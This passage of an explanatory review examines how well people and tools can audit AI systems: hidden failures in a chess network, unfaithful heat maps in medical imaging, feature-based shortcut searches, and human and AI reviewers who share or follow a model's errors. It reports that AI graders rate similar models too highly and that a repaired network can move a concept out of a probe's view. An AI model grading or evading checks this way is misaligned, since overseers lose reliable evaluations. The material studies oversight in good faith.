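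Sandmann and colleagues found the move the network would have chosen at each of its 15 layers by sending that layer's activity to the output stage and switching off everything the later layers would add. Playing strength rose from an Elo rating of about 600 after the first layer to about 2,270 for the full network.

They then gave the network 10,000 chess puzzles, each with one clearly winning line, and it solved 88.6%. Their figures imply that in about 450 of the roughly 1,140 failures, a middle layer had produced the solution but the final layer produced a different answer. The researchers call these *forgotten puzzles*.

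The team collected 8,648 forgotten puzzles from a larger database. In 87.3% of them the solution involved a sacrifice, and in 68.3% the network replaced the right move with a quiet one. A second output of the network estimates who will win. In 97% of the puzzles, that estimate was more favorable after the right move than after the move the network chose.

The look-ahead was still working. A probe could read the third move of the solution in up to 79% of forgotten puzzles, compared with 90% of solved ones. Cutting the single connection that carries information about the third move back to the first also had a larger effect in 61.6% of cases than cutting all 4,095 other connections in the same component, so information about later moves influenced the network's choice.

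The late layers, however, increasingly favoured moves that kept the network's own king safe and reduced the opponent's threats. To test whether this preference caused the network to fail the forgotten puzzles, the researchers used *steering*, which means adding a chosen pattern to the network's internal activity. Their pattern would make the network give less weight to the opponent's threats. With this change, the network solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. On the general set of 10,000, it solved 519 puzzles it had previously failed, but failed 129 it had previously solved.

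This is good evidence that a preference for safe moves contributes to the failures. But besides recovering discarded answers, steering also solved about a third of the puzzles that no layer had solved before, which suggests that it makes the network more likely to play risky moves in general. That helps in puzzles, where the winning move is often a sacrifice, but it could hurt play in ordinary games. The researchers also don't know exactly how the late layers implement the preference.

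Roughly 2,000 of the forgotten puzzles were checkmates in two moves, so a reviewer who had found the look-ahead and confirmed that it worked might have wrongly certified that the network would not miss a simple checkmate. Similarly, a medical network could contain a sound detector of diseased tissue and still report a healthy lung because a later layer gave more weight to the patient's age. Reviewers can learn what a system is able to compute by finding a good algorithm inside it, but they need to test the output to learn how often the system acts on the result.

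These results describe the network mostly on its own, whereas Leela normally uses it to guide a search through possible continuations. Sandmann and colleagues tested the forgotten puzzles with the kind of search used in training, and it gave the right move 93.1% of its visits on average. The full engine also found the right moves if it could search for long enough, though the late layers' preference made this take longer. The flaw therefore matters much more to someone who runs the network without search, so a reviewer needs to know which version people will use.

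### Where heat maps mislead

Heat maps are the form of interpretability that doctors are most likely to see. *Artificial intelligence in digital pathology* describes how a pathologist might use one. If the map highlights abnormal tumour cells, the pathologist can judge whether those cells fit the prediction. If it highlights a fold in the tissue, the system may have learned a shortcut.

In 86.7% of evaluations in *High performance white blood cell classification using ensemble CNNs*, experts reported more trust in the system after seeing its maps. But the paper warns that experts' agreement with a map doesn't prove the map is faithful.

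*Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026) summarises several known problems with saliency maps. Some methods produce maps that barely depend on what the network has learned. Others do little better than chance at ranking the parts of an image by importance, when tested by removing the top-ranked parts and retraining the network. Changes too small to see can also alter an image's map.

A heat map can pass one of these tests and still miss the area that radiologists would mark. Chapagai and colleagues, who found that heat maps barely helped to flag errors at a new hospital, confirmed that their maps depended on what their two chest X-ray networks had learned. Yet the brightest point fell inside the area that radiologists had outlined for only 57.5% of findings with one network and 38.1% with the other. Radiologists who marked a single point placed it inside the area 88.8% of the time.

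In one common network design, the score is an average of contributions from each part of the image, and the map displays those same contributions. The map can therefore show which parts of the image led to a wrong score, but it isn't independent evidence of whether the score is wrong.

Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026), in *Attention Without Grounding*, tested heat maps from newer medical models that answer written questions about X-rays. They divided each image into 256 patches, covered them one at a time and recorded how much the model's answer shifted. They then calculated how well these shifts correlated with the model's heat map. A correlation of 1 would mean that the map ranked the patches perfectly by importance, and 0 would mean that it was unrelated to their importance.

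For three versions of Google's MedGemma, the correlations were between −0.17 and −0.05 on one set of X-rays and about +0.06 on another. The maps therefore showed almost nothing about which patches mattered, although the change of sign makes it doubtful that they consistently highlighted the wrong ones. Another model, LLaVA-RAD, had a correlation of +0.14, but it gave the same answer without the image 99.1% of the time, so a map had very little to explain.

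Sadanandan and Behzadan contrast these models with two ordinary X-ray classifiers, whose maps matched the radiologists' outlines better than chance. But one of the classifiers and the best MedGemma version each had about 21% of their map inside the outlines, so the contrast is weaker than it sounds, and the patch-covering test is stronger evidence.

Heat maps are still useful for raising suspicions to test, as they did in the COVID-19 and hip fracture studies. But they are much better at pointing to a problem, such as reliance on lettering in the corner, than at ruling one out. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* (2025) points out that networks can use cues that people cannot see, so even when a map highlights the lungs, the network could be relying on such a cue within them.

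### Audits of medical models

Some researchers now look inside medical models for shortcuts nobody has named in advance. Fel and colleagues at Goodfire, an interpretability company, tried this on collapsed lung detection. They built a training set of 1,152 X-rays in which every patient with a collapsed lung had a chest drain and nobody else did, so the drain predicted the diagnosis perfectly.

The search had four steps:

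1. The researchers trained a *sparse autoencoder*, a network that re-expresses internal activity as a large set of features, only a few of which are active at once. Theirs had 12,288.
2. They kept the 120 features that best separated patients with a collapsed lung from the others.
3. They asked a language model, Claude Opus 5.5, to describe each feature and score how likely it was to be a cue other than the disease itself. It received no labels showing which patients had drains.
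4. They used the 38 highest-scoring features to retrain the last stage of the classifier so that it would rely on them less.

The language model picked out chest drains, but also heart-monitor leads, text markers and the edges of the image. To measure the effect of retraining, the researchers divided 100 test patients into four groups of 25, by whether they had a collapsed lung and whether they had a drain. Before the repair, accuracy in the worst group was 33.3%. Some versions of the repair matched or exceeded the 56% the researchers achieved by training on balanced data.

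This is a promising way to find shortcuts, but the repaired system was not a good detector. On a yes-or-no question, 56% is barely better than guessing, and one patient in a group of 25 changes the score by four points. The search also used a language model to judge each feature by what medicine already counts as evidence of a collapsed lung, so it could reject a valid but unfamiliar cue. A reviewer would do better to test the listed features at other hospitals before removing any of them.

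Other teams have begun to use similar features. *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Medical Image Representation Learning* (2026) reports that general-purpose medical image models contain features that correspond to anatomy and can be described in words. *PSF-Med* (2026) uses features to study why MedGemma sometimes changes its answer when someone rewords a question. A model can become more consistent without using the image better. Of the three versions that Sadanandan and Behzadan tested, the one that changed its answers least often had the worst-matching heat maps. It also gave the same answer to as many as 77.9% of questions when the image was removed.

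A small study of text on X-rays shows how easily an audit can mistake a model's attention to a cue for reliance on it. *Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers* (Muhumuza and Kalenzi, 2026) examined 144 *attention heads*, components that select which parts of an image the model uses. One head concentrated on the top-left corner, where hospitals often stamp text, in 62% of 200 chest X-rays. When the researchers painted over that corner with matching texture, the head's attention to the lungs rose by about half in those images.

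Muhumuza and Kalenzi then disabled the head in a classifier trained to diagnose X-rays. The diagnosis changed for 4.9% of the images in which the head had focused on the corner and 5.2% of the others. Disabling two more heads raised these figures to 9.8% and 11.7%. They conclude that other parts of the network also carry the shortcut, and that disabling a few heads therefore cannot expose it. That is possible, but the results would be the same if the classifier ignored the text when making its diagnosis. Painting over the text and checking whether the diagnosis changes would be a more direct test.

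### What an inspection costs

Most of these tools need access to a model's internal activity, which a hospital rarely has for a system it buys, so the developer or an outside auditor would have to use them. Covering patches of an image needs only ordinary access, but it takes 256 extra runs of the model for each X-ray at the level of detail that Sadanandan and Behzadan used.

The experiments can require little computing power. Cruz ran all the experiments on Leela in two days on one consumer graphics card. Expert time is a greater constraint. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that a trained person can usually understand one of their graphs within one or two hours when the method works, and follow-up tests can take longer. If three in four attempts fail and failed attempts take as long, each useful explanation of a short prompt takes about a working day. That may be reasonable for investigating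 a suspected failure mode, but not for checking every patient's result.

Developers often build medical systems on the same pretrained network, and *SHORTKIT-ML* warns that a shortcut in that network can carry over to many of them. Auditors who find such a shortcut could therefore alert several hospitals after a single inspection, although each hospital would still need to check whether its own system uses it.

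Repairing a model can make the inspection tools less reliable. Fel and colleagues found that a network trained to satisfy a probe may move the concept to where the probe no longer detects it. New linear probes found the concept again in most of their experiments, so an auditor should train new probes after any repair. The bird classifier shows that these can also fail if they are all linear.

An inspection that finds nothing wrong is weak evidence that a model is sound. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a system relies on a serious shortcut, and an inspection would detect it a quarter of the time and never raise a false alarm. A clean result lowers the chance only to 0.15 ÷ 0.95, or about 16%. Lindsey and colleagues warn that their method would very likely miss important computations. Finding a suspicious feature is more useful, because it gives the reviewer something specific to test.

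## Learning cues and concepts that people did not use

Sometimes a reviewer finds an unfamiliar cue that is valid, such as a sign of disease that radiologists never looked for. Before relying on it, the reviewer has to find out what the cue is, learn to recognise it, and check that it holds in new cases.

### Extracting new ideas from AlphaZero

AlphaZero, a chess program from Google DeepMind, learned entirely by playing against itself. Its network still represents many concepts that human players use, according to *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*. *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025) looked for concepts that people don't use.

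Before it moves, AlphaZero explores many continuations and picks the one it rates best. The researchers recorded the network's internal activity at each position along a line that AlphaZero chose and a worse line that it rejected. They then looked for a *concept vector*, a list of weights that makes the weighted sum of this activity higher on the chosen line than on the rejected line at every step. Of the lists that do this, they picked the one with the smallest total weight, which leaves most weights at zero.

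In this invented example, each position produces only three numbers.

| | Chosen line | Rejected line |
|---|---|---|
| After move 1 | 2, 5, 1 | 1, 5, 2 |
| After move 2 | 4, 5, 3 | 1, 6, 3 |

Only the first number is higher on the chosen line both times, so a weight of 1 on that number and 0 on the others is enough. One layer in the study has 16,384 numbers.

A vector that separates one pair of lines may mean nothing in other positions, so the researchers applied two filters. The first tested whether another program could learn the concept. They collected more positions that fit the vector and used them as puzzles, with AlphaZero's move as the solution. The student was an earlier version of AlphaZero that agreed with the final one on fewer than a fifth of the puzzles. The researchers trained it on some of the puzzles, tested it on the rest, and compared it with a student trained on random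 positions from AlphaZero's games. This filter removed 97.6% of the concepts.

The second filter, for novelty, kept a concept only if patterns in the network's activity on AlphaZero's own games reproduced its vector better than patterns from grandmasters' games did. This removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts, so about 175 in every 10,000 would survive both filters. A surviving concept is unusual in a sample of grandmaster games, but some player may still have thought of it.

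### Teaching the ideas to grandmasters

Four grandmasters then tried to learn some of these concepts. They included Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion, and Gukesh Dommaraju, who later won the title. Each first solved four puzzles for each of three or four concepts, then studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's preferred continuations, and finally solved new puzzles on the same concepts. The researchers never told them what the concepts were.

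| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after | Reported rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | 42 points |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | 25 points |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | 16 points |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 | 6 points |

The published counts indicate that the final test had 15 puzzles, in which case the last rise would be 9 points. Together the four solved 13 of 52 puzzles (25%) before the lesson and 24 of 51 (47%) after it.

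All four improved, but the evidence is weak. Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, fell on two and stayed the same on three. If rises and falls were equally likely, a split at least as uneven as eight to two would happen about 11% of the time. Schut and colleagues report a significant average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12. Applying the usual formula to their counts gives a standard error of at least 0.3, which makes the gain less certain.

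The study also had no control group. Grandmasters who had studied AlphaZero's solutions to unrelated puzzles might have improved just as much, simply by learning to look for strange moves. The researchers acknowledge this, though they argue that players this strong already look for such moves. Their test on the AI student did include this kind of comparison.

An answer counted as correct only if it matched AlphaZero's move, so a grandmaster who found a different move of equal strength got no credit. A player could also score higher by learning to predict AlphaZero without playing any better. But the scores may understate what the grandmasters learned. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the study, reports that the grandmasters often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their final comments but then chose another.

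### A concept learned and a concept missed

One grandmaster solved none of four puzzles before the lesson and two of four afterwards. The puzzles tested a concept that combines improving one's own pieces with restricting the opponent's and provoking weaknesses. In one of the first four puzzles, the grandmaster moved a bishop straight to a natural square. AlphaZero first used the bishop to provoke a pawn move, then retreated it to the same square. The pawn move weakened the black king, so White could later give up the queen for a lasting advantage. Without that pawn move, White would lose after giving up the queen.

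In the final test, the grandmaster found a bishop move that forced an enemy rook into a passive position before White started play on the other side of the board. Both the move and the position were different, so the grandmaster had not just memorised a solution.

Another concept was to value space and active pieces above material. In an early puzzle, White was a pawn down, and the grandmaster chose the same pawn advance as AlphaZero but missed some of the ideas behind it. In a later puzzle on this concept, the grandmaster considered AlphaZero's pawn move but rejected it because Black could reply with a rook move to try to keep extra material. AlphaZero rated the rook as badly placed there and kept advancing the pawn. The grandmaster's correct answer in the first puzzle was therefore poor evidence that they had understood the concept.

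### Turning an engine's ideas into rules

The grandmasters learned the concepts from examples, without names for them. The researchers later described some of the concepts in words, but warned that the descriptions might be incomplete. Press and Golubev (2026), in *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs*, used explanations precise enough for a computer to check. Each is a *motif*, a short program that answers a yes-or-no question about a position, such as whether the player to move has more material.

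Their test starts with two possible moves, one that keeps a modest advantage and one that loses it. The engine Stockfish plays out several continuations after each. A language model sees four positions that follow the better move and four that follow the worse one, and proposes motifs that are true only of the first group. The researchers then check each motif on 24 unseen positions:

- eight that follow the better move, where the motif should be true;
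- eight that follow the worse move, where it should be false;
- eight *nearby negatives*, which start with the better move but include a later mistake that loses the advantage, so the motif should be false here too.

A motif's score is the lowest of its three accuracies, so a motif that got the first two groups entirely right and every nearby negative wrong would score zero, even though it would be right on 16 of 24 positions. In one case, "Black has a pawn on d6" separated the first two groups but was also true of a nearby negative.

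The models did badly when the researchers asked them directly for explanations, with Anthropic's Fable 5 averaging 3.1%. The researchers' method, BinProp, instead has a model propose motifs over 100 rounds. BinProp keeps motifs that are more common in winning positions than in losing ones in a collection of 200,000 positions, and rejects most that overlap heavily with motifs it already has. To explain a move, it picks the motifs that best fit that case. BinProp raised Fable 5's score to 29.6%, the highest of the eight models tested.

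That is still low, given that a program that tossed a coin for every position would average about 35%. The coin would rarely do very badly on any of the three groups, whereas a real motif can fail on a whole group at once because the positions in it are so similar. The best explanations are much better than the ones models give when asked directly, but a student could not rely on them.

The motifs seem to contain some useful chess knowledge. When sets of ten motifs were used to build simple position evaluators, the sets with higher scores agreed with Stockfish more often (a correlation of 0.66). Fifteen titled players preferred BinProp's explanation to the direct one in 59.9% of 232 choices, but the 95% interval runs from 48.5% to 70.9%, so this could be chance. When two players judged the same pair of explanations, they agreed only 63% of the time, which is another reason not to rely on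 whether an explanation sounds right to an expert.

Some motifs are also easier to learn from. Nineteen of Fable 5's 20 motifs combine several ideas, so one motif can be true for different reasons in different positions. Another model, Opus 5, scored almost the same (29.1%), but 20 of its 30 motifs each concern a single idea.

Press and Golubev state that they test whether an explanation generalises, not whether it matches the engine's own reasoning. BinProp does not examine Stockfish's internal workings. A player could therefore learn something true about chess from a motif that does not help identify the positions Stockfish misjudges.

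### Knee pain that the standard grade misses

Unlike chess, medicine often has no clear result to check against, and developers train many systems to reproduce doctors' judgements. *Machine learning for healthcare that matters* points out that this limits these systems to the doctors' own level of performance. It recommends training on outcomes that matter to patients where possible, and cites a study of knee X-rays by Pierson and colleagues (2021) as an example.

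Doctors usually grade knee arthritis from 0 to 4 on a scale that researchers developed decades ago in white British populations. In US data, Black patients report more knee pain than other patients with the same grade. The extra pain may come from outside the knee, for instance from stress, or from physical problems that the X-rays show but the grade leaves out.

The researchers trained a network mainly to predict each patient's reported pain, using 25,049 observations from 2,877 patients, and tested it on 1,295 others. A network trained to predict the grade could at best have reproduced it, without any signs of pain it leaves out. Training on pain rewarded the network for finding any sign in the image that correlated with pain, whether or not radiologists had a name for it.

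Black patients' pain was 10.6 points worse on a 100-point scale. The table shows how much of this gap and two others remained after the researchers adjusted for each measure of severity.

| Gap in pain | No adjustment | Adjusted for standard grade | Adjusted for network's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black and other patients | 10.6 | 9.7 | 6.1 |
| Lower and higher income | 4.2 | 3.5 | 2.9 |
| Without and with a college degree | 5.3 | 4.9 | 3.7 |

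The standard grade accounted for 9% of the racial gap and the network's prediction for 43%. *Machine learning for healthcare that matters* overstates this result when it says the model eliminated racial disparities, since more than half the gap remained. The network was also a weak predictor of any one person's pain, explaining 16% of the variation between knees, compared with 10% for the grade.

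These X-rays came from the Osteoarthritis Initiative. According to Dartmouth Health, so did the ones in the study of beer and refried beans. The pain network could likewise have used cues such as the patient's sex or clinic, so the checks against them matter more than the headline result:

- **Known signs.** The researchers adjusted for the grade and 18 other features that radiologists record. The network's prediction was as strongly related to pain as before.
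- **Personal characteristics.** The relationship weakened only slightly after adjustment for race, income and education. It also survived adjustment for clinic, age, sex, weight and several other factors.
- **Other clinics.** The researchers retrained the network on four of the five clinics and tested it on the fifth, repeating this for each clinic. On average it accounted for 31% of the racial gap, compared with 7% for the grade.
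- **Later pain.** Among patients with equal pain at the start, those with worse predictions were more likely to have severe pain later.

Diverse training data also helped. A network trained without any Black patients reduced the racial gap 2.3 times as much as the grade did, while networks trained on diverse sets of the same size reduced it 4.9 times as much on average.

This is good evidence that the X-rays contain signs of pain that the grade misses. But all five clinics belonged to one research project, and adjustment can account only for recorded factors. The researchers also could not determine which features of the knee the network used, so radiologists cannot learn these signs from the study.

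The sign could still affect treatment. In a simulation, the researchers identified possible candidates for knee replacement by severe pain and severe arthritis, using the network's prediction instead of the standard grade to judge the arthritis. The share of Black patients' knees that qualified rose from 11% to 22%. A trial is needed to find out whether those patients would benefit from surgery.

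### What judges see in a face

In *Machine Learning as a Tool for Hypothesis Generation*, Ludwig and Mullainathan (2024) were able to name the cues their network had learned. They trained it on police photographs from Mecklenburg County, North Carolina, to predict whether a judge would jail a defendant before trial. Judges jailed the quarter of defendants with the highest predictions 20.4 percentage points more often than the quarter with the lowest. The jailing rates of people arrested for violent and non-violent crimes differed by only 4.8 points.

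Race, skin colour, age and sex did not explain this, and neither did features that psychologists already knew about, such as how trustworthy a face looks. The remaining cues would have been hard to find by showing people real photographs with high and low predictions, because two real faces differ in too many ways. If faces had 100 independent yes-or-no features, each present in half of all people, two faces would differ on about 50 of them, and most of those differences would have nothing to do with the judge's decision.

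The researchers instead used a generator to make two versions of the same face, one with a higher predicted risk of detention and one with a lower risk, much as the skin cancer study did with photographs of moles. They showed the pairs to online participants and asked which version had the higher predicted risk. Participants received feedback, and their accuracy rose from slightly above chance to nearly 70%. When asked to describe the difference, many independently said that one face looked better groomed. The researchers then generated new pairs that did not differ in grooming, and participants named a second feature, a fuller or heavier face.

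The researchers did not name the features themselves because they thought the altered faces were like Rorschach inkblots, in which people may see whatever they already have in mind. Agreement among strangers is better evidence, but the strangers could still be wrong about what the network used. Separate participants therefore rated photographs for each feature, and their ratings correlated with the network's predictions.

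Both features also correlated with judges' decisions. The detention rate was 5.5 percentage points lower for the best-groomed quarter of defendants than for the worst-groomed quarter, and 7 points lower for defendants with the heaviest faces than for those with the thinnest. Staff at a public defender's office and a legal aid society had not known about either pattern.

Finally, the researchers asked volunteers to make imaginary detention decisions, using criminal records and photographs that they had randomly altered. The volunteers chose jail more often when the altered face was less well groomed or less heavy. Because the alterations were random, the faces must have influenced these decisions. However, the volunteers were not judges, and the researchers do not claim to have proved that these features influence judges' decisions.

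Even if they do, they would not be good reasons for jailing anyone. By law, these decisions should depend on the risk that a defendant will flee or be arrested again. The network predicted judges' decisions rather than defendants' behaviour, and the researchers tentatively conclude that the influence of faces reflects mistakes by judges. A system trained on past detention decisions could learn to penalise untidy hair, and this would count as accuracy in tests against further decisions by the same judges.

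### How to test an unfamiliar cue

These studies suggest a procedure for deciding whether an unfamiliar cue is valid:

1. **Extract it.** Find what changes the system's answer, by comparing its internal activity in different cases or by generating altered inputs.
2. **Name it.** Ask people who did not build the system to describe the difference, and have others check whether they can recognise it.
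3. **Predict new cases.** Use the named cue without the AI, preferably on cases from elsewhere. It should predict the outcome better than the cues people already use do by themselves.
4. **Test it.** Change the cue, where possible, and see whether the outcome changes. Check that the outcome is the one that ought to matter, such as a patient's health instead of a doctor's past decision.

None of the studies completed all four steps.

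| Study | Named the cue | Predicted new cases | Changed the cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero concepts | Loosely, after the fact | Grandmasters solved more new puzzles | No, only for concepts people already knew |
| Chess motifs | Yes, as programs | Better than direct explanations, but still poorly | No, but tested similar positions with a later mistake |
| Knee pain | No | Yes, at clinics left out of training | No |
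| Judges' decisions | Yes | Yes, for what judges did | Yes, with volunteers |

At hospital A, a reviewer could use the third step on a faint texture that a network found in lung scans. If portable scanners produce the texture, it will appear in all 500 portable scans, including those of the 25 healthy patients, and in no scans from fixed scanners. If the disease produces it, it should appear mainly in scans of ill patients, on both types of scanner. The reviewer would then check whether the texture adds anything by testing whether it identifies ill patients whom radiologists miss.

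Naming may be the hardest step. Ludwig and Mullainathan acknowledge that their method cannot produce a concept that people do not yet understand, because people have to supply the words. The AlphaZero study suggests a way around this, since its grandmasters may have learned from examples alone. Researchers could try the same with knee X-rays by generating pairs that differ in predicted pain and training radiologists to tell them apart. If the radiologists then predicted new patients' pain better than the standard grade does, they would have learned something useful, even if they could not say exactly what they were seeing.

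## Combining human reviewers with the AI in practice

A hospital could benefit from the pain network even though nobody could say which features of the knee it used, provided the hospital's doctors rely on other features. Reviewers can catch an AI's errors only when they don't make the same ones themselves. An unfamiliar strategy can therefore be an advantage, although in experiments people have often gained much less from it than is mathematically possible.

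### What different errors are worth

Suppose a radiologist and an AI each answer the same 1,000 yes-or-no cases and each get 50 wrong. If their errors are independent, the radiologist will also be wrong on an average of 5% of the 50 cases the AI gets wrong, or 2.5 cases. If they share half their errors, both will be wrong on 25 cases.

Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, measure this *error overlap* with a statistic called Cohen's kappa:

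κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) ÷ (1 − expected agreement)

Observed agreement is the share of cases on which the human and the AI are both right or both wrong. Expected agreement is the share that two independent readers with the same accuracies would reach by chance, here 0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.905. Kappa is 0 if the errors are independent, 1 if the two always err on the same cases, and negative if they share fewer errors than expected by chance.

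| | Independent errors | Half the errors shared |
|---|---|---|
| Both wrong | 2.5 | 25 |
| Only one wrong | 95 | 50 |
| Observed agreement | 0.905 | 0.95 |
| Kappa | 0 | 0.47 |
| Errors left if a person settles every disagreement correctly | 2.5 | 25 |
| Errors left if the person is right in 80% of disagreements | 21.5 | 35 |
| Errors left if the person tosses a coin | 50 | 50 |

A radiologist and an AI that make different errors can make fewer together, but only if someone can judge which is right when they disagree. If that person does no better than a coin toss, the pair will make as many errors as either made alone.

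Kappa is reliable only when the test is large. If two readers each make five errors in a test of 100 cases, one shared error raises kappa from −0.05 to 0.16, and independent readers would share at least one error in about 23% of such tests. Kappa also doesn't measure whether readers gave the same wrong answer, so two readers who err on exactly the same cases get a kappa of 1 even if their wrong answers always differ.

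### How much people and models err together

Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann compared people with image-recognition networks on 1,280 pictures in which one object had the surface texture of another. Pairs of people had an average kappa of 0.331. A person paired with a standard network, ResNet-50, had a kappa of 0.068, barely above chance. ResNet-50 paired with a network modelled on the brain's visual system had a kappa of 0.711. A person would therefore have been a much better check on either network than the other network would have been.

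Those networks are old, and on some tasks, such as Athreya and Malladi's silhouette test, a few newer models have closed the gap.

The difference between people and current language models is clearest when their scores are compared by subject. In *Humanity's First Exam*, people scored 76% on mathematics and algorithms and 84% on questions about images, while the 18 models averaged 98% and 83% respectively. Only the order of the subjects is informative, but it suggests that a human reviewer would add more on images than on mathematics. Human review looks less promising for everyday reasoning. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) reports that changing one word in a problem about cause and effect misled people and language models in similar ways.

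Many developers use a second AI as the reviewer because it is cheaper than a person. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) measured how similar models' mistakes are, using a version of kappa that also accounts for which wrong answers the models favoured and how strongly. Across 130 language models, the more capable ones made more similar mistakes, even when different companies had built them.

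The similarity also affected how models graded one another. Nine models marked answers from 39 models without seeing the correct answers, and all nine tended to give higher marks to models that resembled them, even after the researchers allowed for accuracy. A large model from the Qwen family rated a small Qwen model 71% correct and a Llama model 67% correct, but on multiple-choice versions of the questions, the small Qwen model scored 41% and the Llama model scored 51%.

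*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) reports that when two models both answered a four-option question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time. Random choices among the wrong options would match 33% of the time. That baseline is probably too low, since some wrong options would tempt anyone, but a reviewer who makes the same mistake as the AI won't catch it, whatever the cause.

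More recent tests have had similar results. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that when models failed a question, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4%. If 15 models were each right 80% of the time and erred independently, a majority vote would be right more than 99% of the time.

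Asking the same model twice is an even weaker check. In *From Seeing to Reporting* (2026), where models had to click on items in images, a second run repeated between 64% and 83% of a model's errors. Checking with a different model worked better, but where the two checks could be compared directly, it let through at most 1.5 percentage points fewer errors.

### When reviewers follow the AI into its mistakes

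Even a reviewer whose errors would otherwise differ may stop being independent after seeing the AI's answer, because of automation bias.

In the best-known experiment on mammograms, *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), 27 radiologists rated how suspicious 50 mammograms looked, using the standard scale. They believed an AI was suggesting a rating for each one. The suggestions were correct for the first ten mammograms, which gave the radiologists reason to trust them, but wrong for 12 of the other 40.

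| Radiologists | Right when the suggestion was right | Right when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The review *Augmentation or erosion?* cautions against applying these figures directly to practice, because the experimenters invented the AI's suggestions. The suggestions were also wrong on 30% of the later mammograms, an error rate few hospitals would tolerate. And the readers saw a suggestion every time, so the results don't show how they would have rated the 12 mammograms without one.

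Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) made that comparison in a smaller experiment with a commercial system, reported in *Automation bias in action*. Ten readers from the British breast screening service examined 60 mammograms without AI and again six weeks later with it. The researchers deliberately included 14 cancers that the AI missed. The readers' median sensitivity on these cancers was 71% without the AI and 39% with it.

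Suppose an AI misses 20 of 100 cancers and these rates hold in practice. A reader working alone would find about 14 of the 20, but only about eight after seeing that the AI had marked nothing. The AI would have to help the reader find about six more of the other 80 cancers to make up the loss.

False alarms had the opposite effect. On 14 healthy mammograms that the AI had wrongly marked, the readers correctly cleared 21% without the AI and 39% with it. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that the researchers think readers may dismiss false marks, and that they urge developers to concentrate on reducing misses. The low figure of 21% also suggests that the readers and the AI made errors on many of the same healthy mammograms, even when the readers worked without the AI.

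Less experienced readers may find false alarms harder to dismiss. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, inexperienced readers rated aneurysm-free scans as unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without AI, but in only 7 of 30 when the AI had raised a false alarm. Very experienced readers did so in 19 of 30 readings under both conditions. The study had only nine readers.

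### When reviewers make too little of the AI

The largest experiment on radiologists found nearly the opposite problem. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI predictions and patients' clinical histories help radiologists read chest X-rays, using 227 radiologists and 324 X-rays. For each reading, the radiologists saw the X-ray only, or saw it with the AI's prediction, the patient's history, or both. *OmniMechanism Design for Human-AI Collaboration with Impressionable Minds* (2026) reanalyses one design from the experiment, in which 159 radiologists each read 60 cases, 15 in each condition.

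The histories improved the radiologists' performance on average, but the AI's predictions did not. According to Agarwal and colleagues, the predictions did not help because the radiologists gave them too little weight and treated them as independent of their own readings, although both came largely from the same images.

When the radiologist and the AI agree, treating their judgments as independent makes the radiologist too confident, much as a doctor using the hip fracture network could count a priority order twice. When they disagree, underweighting the AI keeps the radiologist too close to a first opinion that may be wrong. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that unless radiologists can learn to avoid these mistakes, it is usually best to give each case to either a radiologist or the AI, and rarely to a radiologist with AI assistance.

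This is consistent with the mammography experiments, because a reader can give an AI too little weight on average and still follow it when it is wrong. Readers need to change their minds in the right cases, and neither trusting the AI more nor trusting it less will achieve that by itself.

Long experience with a system may not settle the matter either. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (2026) followed radiologists who used an AI to look for blood clots in the lungs. Their disagreements with it fell sharply at first and then levelled off, and radiologists still differed greatly from one another after years of use. They may have disagreed with the AI less because they had learned when it was right, or because they had stopped checking.

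### Whether explanations help reviewers catch errors

Experiments give little support for the common hope among developers that explanations will help reviewers tell good answers from bad ones, even setting aside doubts about whether the explanations are faithful. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes a test in which 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% alone, 87.7% with an AI's prediction, and 88.5% with both the prediction and a heat map. The gain from adding the heat map was not statistically significant.

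*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour et al., 2023) tested heat maps where they should be most useful, with a model relying on a bad cue that the map might reveal. The 457 hospital clinicians diagnosed written cases of patients with acute breathing failure and were right 73.0% of the time without AI. Predictions from a deliberately biased model lowered their accuracy by 11.3 percentage points. When they also saw heat maps of what the model had used, their accuracy was still 9.1 points lower than without AI, and the difference between the two drops could easily be due to chance.

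Written explanations can make matters worse for people without medical training. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, asked 623 members of the public to tell melanoma from harmless moles in 12 photographs each. The AI was right on ten of each person's photographs and wrong on two. Some participants saw only its prediction and confidence. Others also saw a heat map, similar images, or an explanation written by a language model.

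| Change in the public's accuracy | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | +8.6 points | −14.6 points | +4.8 points |
| With heat map | +9.5 points | −15.3 points | +5.5 points |
| With similar images | +10.9 points | −17.0 points | +6.3 points |
| With written explanation | +13.4 points | −21.1 points | +7.7 points |

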